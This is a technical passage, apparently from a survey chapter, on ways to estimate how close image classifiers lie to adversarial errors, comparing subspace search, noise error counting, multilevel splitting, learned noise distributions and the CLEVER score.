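If the tester has gradients, searching a subspace no longer saves compute. One backward pass gives the gradient for the whole input, and projecting it onto the subspace takes very little compute, so a step takes about the same compute for any m. The tester could instead run the attack on the full input and skip the conversion. The subspace estimate is then mainly useful as a check. For example, if a full-space attack finds an error at distance 1 and a 48-dimensional search finds one at distance 2, the converted estimate is 0.25, and the attack has probably missed a closer error.

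A larger m makes the estimate less noisy but requires more queries. For a flat boundary, the relative error of one estimate is roughly 1/√(2m), or about 10% for m = 48. Averaging the estimates from ten such subspaces reduces the error about as much as using one 480-dimensional subspace, and takes about as many queries per search step. On a curved boundary the larger subspace is better, because the search travels a shorter distance.

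Searching a small subspace can also require invalid pixel values. Reaching an error along a random line typically changes each value by about the adversarial distance. If that distance is 0.7 and pixels range from 0 to 1, most of the perturbed values would fall outside the range. With m = 48, the typical change is about 0.1. The boundary is much closer in subspaces built from adversarial directions, but even there Paiton and colleagues discarded up to 60% of the random directions for an undefended network and 40% for an adversarially trained one, because the boundary point was not a valid image.

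Only the search still depends on an attack. For any m above 1, the tester needs an optimiser to find the shortest perturbation in the subspace that causes an error. If the optimiser returns one 20% longer than necessary, the estimate rises by 20%. Godfrey and colleagues had this problem with PGD because, with some standard step sizes, the perturbation never grew to the permitted size, so the attack was weaker than its settings implied. They solved it by calculating how far T random steps would move the perturbation and setting the step size to 2ε/√T for the l2 norm, where ε is the permitted size.

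A poor optimiser causes the largest errors on undefended networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 4/255 per value. Its accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step FGSM attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. A subspace search built on the one-step attack would therefore overestimate the distance for many images. Gradient masking also leads to overestimates, and finite differences do not always get around it. For example, if a defence rounds the pixel values, a small change to the input may leave the network's output unchanged.

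An error found inside the subspace is a real error, so its distance from the input, before conversion, is an upper bound on the adversarial distance. Multiplying by √(m/d) gives an estimate that is no longer a bound. It can be too low if the subspace lines up well with the direction to the boundary, and too high if the subspace lines up badly, if the search is poor, or if errors occupy a narrow spike that points at the input and that the subspace misses. Paiton and colleagues argue that such spikes are not the usual cause of adversarial examples, because the boundary stayed close to the image throughout the subspaces they measured.

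### Flatness after adversarial training

Fawzi and colleagues tested only networks without adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later trained an already trained CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples for another 20 passes through the data. They measured the curvature of the loss around 100 test images, using gradients at nearby points to capture bending over a realistic distance. The curvature fell sharply, and slices of the decision boundary looked flatter. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The simple attack did almost as well as the strong one, which is consistent with lower curvature. The search inside a subspace should therefore be easier on such networks.

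They also trained networks with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples. One reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Flatness thus seems to account for much of the robustness. A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), describes flatness as a general property of more robust models.

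Paiton and colleagues' direct measurements also support the method. On 50 test images, the boundary curved less within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions. A semi-random search uses random subspaces, so it mostly encounters the flatter parts of the boundary. Curvature in random subspaces also differed less between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, which suggests that the square-root relation should not change much between them.

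A flatter boundary does not guarantee a better estimate, however, because Fawzi and colleagues' condition limits the product of curvature and distance, and adversarial training increases the distance. In Paiton and colleagues' tests, the typical adversarial distance rose from 0.1–0.25 to 0.5–1. Curvature has to fall by the same factor to keep the product constant.

### How widely adversarial directions are spread

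In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) use a quantity they call adversarial sparsity to measure how many directions lead to errors, which the distance to the nearest error does not show. For the l2 norm, they fix a perturbation size ε and pick a random direction. They run PGD restricted to perturbations of size ε within some angle of that direction, and use binary search to find the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds. Sparsity is this angle averaged over 100 random directions. A large value means that adversarial perturbations are rare, or at least hard to reach from a typical direction.

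On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, an undefended network had an average sparsity of 0.180 radians, or about 10 degrees. Adversarially trained networks averaged between 0.515 and 0.590 radians, about 30 to 34 degrees. The averages include only images on which an attack of that size succeeds, so the adversarially trained networks' scores describe only the images on which they are still vulnerable.

A flat boundary explains an angle of 10 degrees without errors being everywhere. If the boundary is at distance ρ, a perturbation of size ε crosses it when its angle to the shortest route is at most arccos(ρ/ε). In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to that route, so its angle to the nearest error is about arcsin(ρ/ε). A sparsity of 0.180 therefore corresponds to an adversarial distance of about 0.09, close to the lower end of what Paiton and colleagues measured for an undefended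 network. Olivier and Raj also found that the angle varied little between directions, with a standard deviation below 0.022. A flat boundary would give about 0.018.

For networks with nearly flat boundaries, then, sparsity in the l2 norm is largely another measure of the adversarial distance. The noise error rate can still be tiny. With a flat boundary and a sparsity of 0.180, fewer than one in 10²² random perturbations of size 0.5 would cause an error.

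Sparsity can reveal differences between models with the same robust accuracy. Olivier and Raj tested three preprocessing defences that stronger attacks had already reduced to 0% accuracy: JPEG compression, coarser colour values and spatial smoothing. None raised the l2 sparsity above the undefended network's 0.180. For the l-infinity norm, they started from a random pattern in which every value changes by the full permitted amount, then counted how many randomly chosen values the attacker must control to find an error. The attacker needed about 57 values for the undefended network, 81 with JPEG compression and 78 with smoothing. These two defences therefore remove some l-infinity adversarial perturbations, although a strong attack still succeeds on every image.

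Adversarially trained networks with higher robust accuracy did not always have higher sparsity. A basic PGD-trained network had 47.19% l-infinity accuracy and a sparsity of 277 values, while a larger and better-trained one had 65.83% accuracy and a sparsity of 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first fixes the images that already had few adversarial perturbations, which leaves the most vulnerable images in the sparsity average.

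Measuring sparsity relies on an attack even more than the semi-random method does. With 100 directions, 10 rounds of binary search and 20 PGD steps per round, one image requires 20,000 gradient evaluations, which take a few seconds in batches on one graphics card. A weak attack fails at angles where a stronger one would succeed, which makes adversarial perturbations look rarer than they are. Olivier and Raj therefore gave PGD a differentiable version of JPEG compression and approximate gradients for the other two defences.

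## Counting errors under random noise

Counting errors under random noise is simpler than searching inside a random subspace because it needs no optimiser. The tester adds fresh Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and counts the wrong answers. Each copy takes one query. The tester needs only the predicted labels, so a defence that masks its gradients does not distort the count.

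### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts each input value by an independent random amount, typically about σ. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the input. Movement parallel to the boundary does not affect the prediction, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many input values there are. The model errs when it exceeds r, so the noise error rate μ is

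$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* inverts this relation to get a distance from an error rate:

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the boundary is two standard deviations away, and the model errs on 2.3% of noisy copies, or about one in 44. With σ = 0.1 the boundary is five standard deviations away, and the model errs on about one copy in 3.5 million. Cutting the noise by a factor of 2.5 makes errors roughly 80,000 times rarer, so the probe is practical only if the tester picks a suitable σ.

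The noise is far longer than the distance it is used to measure. Its squared length is the sum of d squared components, each averaging σ², so its length is about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, that is 13.9, about 28 times the distance of 0.5. In the paper's example, a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Its nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away.

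Sampling error affects the estimated distance much less than it affects the rate. If the true rate is 1%, a tester who draws 10,000 copies sees 100 errors, give or take 10. That 10% uncertainty in the rate shifts the distance by less than 2%. If 1,000 copies produce no errors, the rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and a flat boundary would be at least 2.75σ away. To learn more, the tester has to raise σ until errors appear.

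σ has an upper limit because the count assumes that the original label is still correct for every noisy copy. A model with an adversarial distance of 1 reaches a 1% error rate only at σ = 0.43. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of that strength can hide the object in the picture. The probe therefore works best on fragile models.

### How well the formula fits trained networks

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, the researchers found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran PGD to find the nearest error they could. If the boundary is flat, that error should be 2.33σ away. Most of the medians they plotted, each over a group of 50 images, lay close to the predicted line.

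The formula fit the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network worst. The network's errors were farther away than the formula predicts, so counting errors under noise would have understated its robustness. The medians also don't show differences between individual images, and the attack searched only up to an l2 size of 1, so it could not measure larger distances.

One panda photograph in the same paper departs far from the formula's prediction. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", which the formula converts to a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, so the formula was roughly right for poodles. But an attack free to choose any wrong class found an "indri" (a lemur) error at 0.024, about a tenth of the formula's distance. If the boundary with that class were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed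 it, so the indri region near the panda is probably too narrow for noise to hit often.

One result in the paper holds for boundaries of any shape. If a model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps the noisy copies farthest from errors. For example, if the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within about 0.23 of an error, even if the boundary is badly curved. The theorem does not cover the clean image itself, which may be nearer to an error or farther away.

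The researchers measured the same distance on five networks by running 200 steps of PGD from the noisy copies. The distances were already close to the maximum the theorem allows, so these networks could become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors under noise. This is hard. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

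Counting errors under noise can reveal gradient masking because it uses no gradients. The paper tested several ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing and padding. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that resists attacks but doesn't improve accuracy under noise is therefore suspect. There are exceptions, such as an adversarially trained MNIST network in the paper that became more robust to small perturbations without improving under noise.

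### Why noise rarely finds the nearest error

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* proves how rare errors become as the number of input values grows. Let a flat boundary lie at distance ε from the input, and draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. Then

$$P(\text{error}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

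The bracket is less than 1 and the exponent grows with d, so the limit shrinks exponentially. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so very little lies beyond the boundary. For perturbations up to ten times the adversarial distance, the bracket is 0.99. The limit is then 0.495 with two input values, about one in ten million for CIFAR-10, and about one in 10³²⁸ for an ImageNet network with 150,528 input values.

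This paper concludes that random noise is an inefficient way to find adversarial weakness, whereas the earlier one concluded that errors under noise predict it. Both conclusions rest on the same geometry but apply to different noise strengths. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation ten times as long as the adversarial distance has a typical component of only 0.18 times that distance in the direction of the boundary. To cause errors 1% of the time, the perturbation would have to be about 24 times the adversarial distance for CIFAR-10 and about 167 times for ImageNet. As the dimension d grows, errors become exponentially rare if the noise length stays a fixed multiple of the adversarial distance, but the error rate stays the same if σ per input value is fixed, because the noise length then grows as √d.

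The paper also describes an artificial case in which errors stay common in high dimensions. The two classes occupy half-balls whose flat faces touch. Most points then lie very close to the shared face, and their distance to it shrinks as the dimension d grows, so random perturbations of a fixed size keep crossing it.

The experimenters repeated their CIFAR-10 test of two-class networks on German traffic signs and ran a similar test on two pretrained ImageNet networks. The attack moved each correctly classified image along its loss gradient by 256 evenly spaced distances up to 5 and recorded the shortest distance that fooled the network. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they drew the 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii of 2, 5 and 10 times the recorded distance.

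The table gives the share of these images on which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the figures are medians over several class pairs. The last column gives the theorem's upper limit on this share at ten times the radius, which is 2,000 times the limit for one perturbation.

| Test data | Input values | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | Flat-boundary limit at 10 times |
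|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% | 0.02% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

### Curved boundaries or overstated distances

At ten times the recorded radius, about 41% of the CIFAR-10 images failed, a rate some 2,000 times the flat-boundary limit. Either the boundaries are not flat or the recorded distances are too long.

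The attack tried only one direction for each image, the gradient at the clean input, so the recorded distance is only an upper limit and is probably overstated. If the true distance were 0.61 times the recorded one, a flat boundary would produce at least one error in 2,000 samples about half the time. An attack that overstates the distance by a factor of about 1.6 could therefore explain the CIFAR-10 result without any curvature. Single-step attacks often miss nearby errors on undefended networks, as in the curvature experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

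For ImageNet, the attack would have to overshoot by a factor of about 11, but only for one or two images in a hundred. The spacing between the tested lengths could cause some of these overshoots. The shortest non-zero length was about 0.02, so an image 0.002 from the boundary would have a recorded distance ten times the true one.

Curvature can produce the same pattern even when the distances are correct. If the model is right everywhere inside a ball of radius R around the input and wrong everywhere outside it, the nearest error is at distance R and every perturbation longer than R causes an error. Even if the boundary bends less sharply around the input, noise crosses it more often than it would cross a flat boundary at the same distance, so the flat-boundary formula underestimates the distance to the nearest error. If the error region is instead a thin spike pointing at the input, as may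 be the case for the panda, noise misses it and the formula overestimates the distance.

The model misclassified one cat photograph in the paper under 83 of the 2,000 perturbations at ten times the recorded radius. A flat boundary with that error rate would be about 0.61 away, but the attack found its nearest error at 1.94. The attack may have overshot, or the boundary may be curved. The paper used only the single-direction attack, so its data fit both explanations. A stronger attack on the same image could help decide between them, since an error near 0.6 would mean that the first attack had overshot. Repeated failure to find one would suggest a curved boundary.

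Some errors may also have occurred because the noisy inputs were not valid images. The noise changed each value of the cat image by about 0.35 on average (root mean square), and the experimenters did not clip the results to the valid range from 0 to 1.

### Reaching rare errors through easier ones

Counting errors directly takes many queries when errors are rare. Estimating the rate to within about 10% requires around 100 errors, which takes about 350 million queries in the earlier example with r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. Even at more ordinary rates, *Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness for Multi-Class Classification* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) needed around 10,000 noisy copies per input to get a stable estimate for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

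Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a technique called multilevel splitting, which dates from a 1951 study of particles passing through matter. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. The tester needs the model's scores, and computes for each noisy copy a margin s, the highest wrong-class score minus the score of the correct class. The model errs when s reaches zero. For most copies s is well below zero, and the method pushes the sample towards zero in stages:

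1. Draw N noisy copies from the chosen noise distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a threshold at the value that the top 10% of copies reach. If that value is above zero, use zero instead.
3. Record the share of copies at or above the threshold and discard the rest.
4. Refill the sample to N by duplicating survivors at random.
5. Move each copy by M small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the permitted noise region or takes s below the threshold. The duplicates spread out and become an approximately fresh sample of noise at or above the threshold.
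6. Return to step 2 with the new sample, and stop once the threshold reaches zero.

The rejection rule in step 5 is for uniform noise. Other noise distributions need a rule that also accounts for how likely each position is.

The estimated error rate is the product of the shares recorded in each round. For a true rate of 2.9 in ten million, six rounds would each keep 10% of the copies, and in the seventh about 29% would be errors, because 0.1⁶ × 0.29 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Every input that ends with s at or above zero is a real misclassified example that the tester can inspect.

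If the model makes no errors in the permitted region, the threshold keeps rising but never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report a rate of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000 copies and M = 1,000 steps in their first experiment, so each round of moves takes ten million queries. Estimating the rate of 2.9 in ten million takes six rounds, or about 60 million queries, compared with 350 million for direct counting. This modest saving grows quickly as errors become rarer. Estimating a rate of 10⁻²⁰ takes around 200 million queries with splitting and about 10²² with direct counting.

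The first experiment tested multilevel splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172. Direct sampling with ten billion samples missed the eight rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Both methods correctly found no violations of the other 328 properties.

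No formal answers were available for the image classifiers, so Webb and colleagues compared splitting with direct sampling at noise levels where errors were common enough to count. The two methods' estimates agreed on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters. On the CIFAR-100 network, direct sampling took about an hour per estimate and splitting took five to fifteen minutes. Splitting needed more steps per round on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST for similar accuracy, since CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values.

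The error rate can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no test of robustness misses. Webb and colleagues measured an MNIST network's error rate on 50 test images during training with a provable defence against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1. For perturbations of size 0.2, the network kept improving, but at 0.3 its robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The defence's own verification procedure ran out of memory at both sizes.

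Unlike direct counting, multilevel splitting relies on the margin rising as a copy approaches an error. If the margin does not rise near a small pocket of errors, the method discards the copies near the pocket along with the rest and may then report zero. A tester could check with some direct samples, but they would hit such a pocket only if it were fairly large.

### Replacing samples with gradients

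A tester who has the model's gradients can use the flat-boundary formula in reverse, to estimate the error rate from the distance. Han and colleagues approximate the boundary with each wrong class as flat. For wrong class i, gᵢ is the correct class's score minus the score of class i. Dividing gᵢ by the length of its gradient gives the estimated distance to that boundary, and dividing again by σ converts it to standard deviations.

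With two classes, the formula from the start of this section gives the error probability. With more classes, the error regions overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some errors twice. Han and colleagues therefore use a joint normal distribution with one variable per wrong class. The correlations between these variables depend on the angles between the boundaries. The researchers evaluate the distribution by sampling, which for CIFAR-10 takes place in 9 dimensions instead of 3,072 and needs no further model queries.

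They also bound the method's error for quadratic boundaries. The bound grows with σ and with curvature, and is zero for a flat boundary. Because the gradient at the clean input may not represent the model at the noisy copies, they propose a second version that fits the flat approximation over the whole noise distribution.

Counting errors directly can show that they are more common than a flat boundary allows, as it did for the CIFAR-10 images above. The gradient method assumes a flat boundary, so it would miss that discrepancy, and gradient masking could distort its result.

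### When the noise distribution is unknown

A prediction's probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that leave it unchanged. If the model classifies the clean input correctly, this equals one minus the noise error rate. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys 15 papers that estimate this share or a closely related quantity, mostly for image classifiers. The methods include an improved form of multilevel splitting from 2021 and a 2023 estimator that uses gradients to guide the random moves.

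The result depends on the noise distribution the tester chooses. Uniform and Gaussian noise are convenient, but real disturbances such as fog, blur and faulty sensors can behave differently. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate under Gaussian noise but less accurate when contrast changed. Under the most severe contrast change, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

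Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, search for the most damaging noise distribution within a fixed limit on perturbation size. They train a small network to output a mixture of Gaussian distributions for each image. They draw coarse noise from the mixture, enlarge it to the size of the image and squash it into the permitted range. Training lowers the score of the correct class relative to the highest-scoring other class, while the classifier stays fixed. They then draw noise from the learned distribution on new images and count the classifier's errors.

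With each value allowed to change by up to 16/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network (ResNet18) kept the right label for 97.21% of perturbations under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and 76.29% under the learned noise. AutoAttack left 0% of the images correctly classified. These figures cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

Wang and colleagues prove that the true minimum score over a set of noise distributions is never higher than the score under any one distribution in the set, and never lower than worst-case robustness. If the set includes every possible distribution, the minimum equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions always picks the most harmful perturbation. The learned score therefore depends on how broad a set of distributions the tester allows.

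The estimate also depends on how well the search works. In theory, noise that can depend on the image does at least as much damage as noise that can't. With seven Gaussian components, however, the network's accuracy was 84.17% under image-dependent noise and 73.25% under image-independent noise, so the search for image-dependent noise must have missed the minimum by at least 10.9 percentage points. Changing the network that supplies the image features also raised one score from 76.27% to 86.41%. Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative, and it is lower than the usual noise scores, but the true minimum may be lower still.

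Another limit of noise scores is that they can rank adversarially trained networks in the opposite order from an attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained ResNet18 scored 99.84% under uniform noise, 95.59% under learned noise and 51.53% under AutoAttack. A larger network scored higher under both kinds of noise, at 99.97% and 96.33%, but lower under AutoAttack, at 50.35%.

The learned noise also takes longer to obtain than its reported evaluation time suggests. After training, scoring the ordinary ResNet18 takes 4 seconds, against 30 seconds for AutoAttack. But training takes 69 seconds per pass through the data for 50 passes, nearly an hour in total. AutoAttack is therefore much faster for scoring a single model once. The training also follows the classifier's gradients towards errors, which makes it more like an attack than like ordinary noise sampling.

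### Small error rates and the samples behind them

Some definitions count an input as robust if its noise error rate is at most a tolerance κ. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object that no finite sample can verify this condition. A tester can establish only that the rate is probably below κ, so the definition needs a confidence level as well as a tolerance. They argue that the result is hard to interpret and propose a measure based on hypothesis testing instead.

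Any error rate estimated by sampling is uncertain, but in practice the number of samples matters more. A tester needs 299 noisy copies of an input with no errors to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million. These figures apply to one input. A tester who checks 10,000 images this way could wrongly accept up to about 5% of those whose error rates exceed the tolerance.

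The acceptable error rate depends on how often the model runs. If a camera system classifies 30 frames per second, with independent noise in each frame, and errs on one noisy frame in a million, it makes an error about every nine hours. That may be tolerable if the rest of the system can correct a single wrong frame. Zhao links error rates to the safety of a whole system and worst-case robustness to its security.

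An attacker chooses perturbations deliberately, so a low error rate under random noise offers little protection. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 model with a flat boundary errs on one noisy copy in 10²⁰ at σ = 0.05, which is too rare for any tester to observe by direct counting. By the formula, the nearest error is still only 0.46 away, within the l2 limit of 0.5 that tests of CIFAR-10 defences commonly set for attackers. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the closest error may matter more than how common errors are if a real adversary is present, and that their method may fail to find errors that occupy too little of the noise distribution. Security requires a certified radius, which randomized smoothing can derive from noisy counts by changing the classifier.

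## The CLEVER score: estimating steepness from random samples

Counting errors doesn't measure how close the model came to an error at the points where it answered correctly. The CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) also uses random points near an input, but it measures how steeply the model's class scores change at each one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as an attack-agnostic estimate of a lower limit on the adversarial distance. A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope, and "cross" refers to the slope of the difference between two class scores.

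### From a slope to a safe distance

Suppose the input is a single number. The score margin g is the score of the predicted class minus the score of one wrong class, and the model switches to the wrong class when g falls below zero. If g is 2 at the input and never changes by more than 4 per unit of distance, the input must move at least 2/4 = 0.5 before g can reach zero. On a graph, two lines with slopes of 4 and −4 through the starting point form a double cone. The curve of g stays inside this cone, whose lower edges reach zero at a distance of 0.5 on either side of the input.

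The calculation needs the steepest slope anywhere near the input. If the slope at the input is 1, a straight line would put the boundary at a distance of 2, but the curve may steepen and reach zero at 0.6.

The same argument works with thousands of input values. Let c be the predicted class, f the class scores, and Lⱼ the steepest slope of the margin over class j within a ball of radius R around the input x. The prediction cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

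$$\min\left\{\min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j},\; R\right\}.$$

The limit R is needed because Lⱼ applies only within the ball. For l2 perturbations, the slope at a point is the Euclidean length of the margin's gradient. For l-infinity perturbations, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can move every input value by the full amount at once.

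For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, so with two classes the formula gives the exact distance. For a curved one it usually underestimates the distance, because the steepest slope may lie far from the shortest route to the boundary. Weng and colleagues prove that the result also holds for ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks. The quotient is an upper limit on the size of perturbations guaranteed to be harmless, though *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, presents it as an upper limit on adversarial ones.

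### Estimating the steepest slope

Nobody can search a 3,072-dimensional ball exhaustively for its steepest point. CLEVER estimates the slope from random samples instead. For one image and one wrong class, the tester follows these steps:

1. Compute the score margin at the image.
2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point and record its size.
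4. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 sizes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 such maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and read off its upper end, a.
7. Divide the margin by a. If the result is above 5, report 5.

If any wrong class counts as an error, the tester repeats the procedure for every wrong class and takes the smallest score.

The fit in step 6 is necessary because the largest sampled gradient can never exceed the true maximum, and dividing the margin by too small a slope would give too large a score. The tester therefore has to extrapolate beyond the samples. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 illustrate how this can work. The largest of 1,024 draws typically falls about a thousandth short of 1, and the chance that it falls short by more than t/1,024 is about e⁻ᵗ. The maxima from many batches therefore follow a predictable pattern below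 1, and a tester who doesn't know the limit can infer it from that pattern.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem extends this idea to other distributions. If the maximum of ever larger batches settles into a fixed shape after shifting and rescaling, the shape belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet and Gumbel families have no upper end. The reverse Weibull family does, and the probability that a maximum is below y is

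$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

where b sets the spread and c (here a number, not a class) sets the shape. Gradient sizes within the ball have a finite maximum, so Weng and colleagues chose this family and used a as the estimate of the steepest slope.

This choice is plausible but not certain. The maxima of some bounded quantities follow the Gumbel shape, if values near the upper bound are rare enough. The paper also proves that the gradient of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many sizes. Strictly, extreme value theory gives no limiting shape in that case, although there can be so many sizes that the distribution looks smooth.

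Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, which did not reject the reverse Weibull shape for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network and target. They tested the same maxima they had used for the fit, which makes rejection less likely. A good fit to the sampled maxima also can't rule out a steep region that the samples missed. If such a region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, there is about a 95% chance that 512,000 samples would all miss it.

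The samples also lie far from the image. In 3,072 dimensions, 99.8% of the volume of a ball of radius 5 lies within 0.01 of its surface. Nearly every sample is therefore about 5 from the image, whereas the attacks found errors in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of about 0.2. Sampling this far out is valid in theory, because the steepest slope in the large ball is at least as steep as any slope near the image. But the samples show only how the model behaves on very noisy images, so the score relies on the assumption that the model isn't steeper close to the original.

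Sampling gradients works better than an older method that measures slopes between pairs of random points. Each slope captures only the part of the gradient along the line between the two points, typically about 1/55 of its length for CIFAR-10. For random target classes on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the older method gave an average score of 2.497, which was too high because an attack had found errors at an average distance of 0.372. CLEVER's average score was 0.146.

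### The cost of half a million gradients

With the standard settings, CLEVER takes 512,000 gradient evaluations per image and target class. Each evaluation requires one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 1,024,000 passes, about 135 times the AutoAttack package's maximum of 7,566. A ten-class problem has nine wrong classes, so covering all of them takes 4.6 million gradient evaluations per image.

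On one graphics card from 2017, Weng and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds per batch for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, three ImageNet networks. A full run of 500 batches takes 24 to 74 minutes per image and target. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores. Even so, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet models, computed CLEVER for only 100 of its 1,000 images because of the computation required.

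Some researchers now use far fewer samples. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) takes the largest gradient among 100 points per input. This takes little computation, but the sample will probably miss the steepest places, making the model look more robust than it is.

### Scores above a known error

A CLEVER score is certainly wrong as a lower limit if an attack succeeds at a smaller distance, and it may be wrong even if no such attack has been found.

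Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's (CW) and an iterated version of the gradient-sign step. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the average l2 score for any wrong class was 0.072, and the CW attack found errors at an average distance of 0.195. For the l-infinity norm, the score was 0.002, and the iterated attack found errors at 0.018. CLEVER ranked three versions of this network in the same order as the CW attack. The rankings differed on MNIST, where the undefended convolutional network had the lowest score of four networks but the second-highest attack distance.

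The averages do not show failures on individual images. When the attacker aimed for the least likely class, the l2 score exceeded the CW distance for 25% of images on Inception-v3 and 4% on MobileNet and ResNet-50. According to the paper, the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small. On one MNIST network with a modified ReLU, even the average score was too high, at 3.312 compared with an attack distance of 2.349. CLEVER therefore only estimates a lower limit and cannot serve as a certified radius.

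Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, independently checked CLEVER on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each image with PGD in very small steps, stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. They also ran a second attack suited to the norm, then compared the shorter distance with the result of a full CLEVER run. The "augmented" network below was trained on random noise and other random image changes.

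| Network | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Augmented | l2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarially trained | l2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Augmented | l-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

The last row shows the worst result. Siedel and colleagues suggest that training on random noise made the network smooth at random points, where CLEVER samples, but not everywhere. The score is thus least reliable for a model trained on random perturbations like those CLEVER uses.

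Fewer samples made the scores worse. On the ordinary network, the share of l2 scores above the attack distance was 37% with 5 batches of 5 points, 20% with 50 batches of 100, and 15% with the full 500 batches of 1,024. The average score fell by only 9% between the last two settings, so a tester who checks only whether the average has settled could miss many wrong scores on individual images. The full runs took between 19 and 32 hours per network, longer than any other test in the study.

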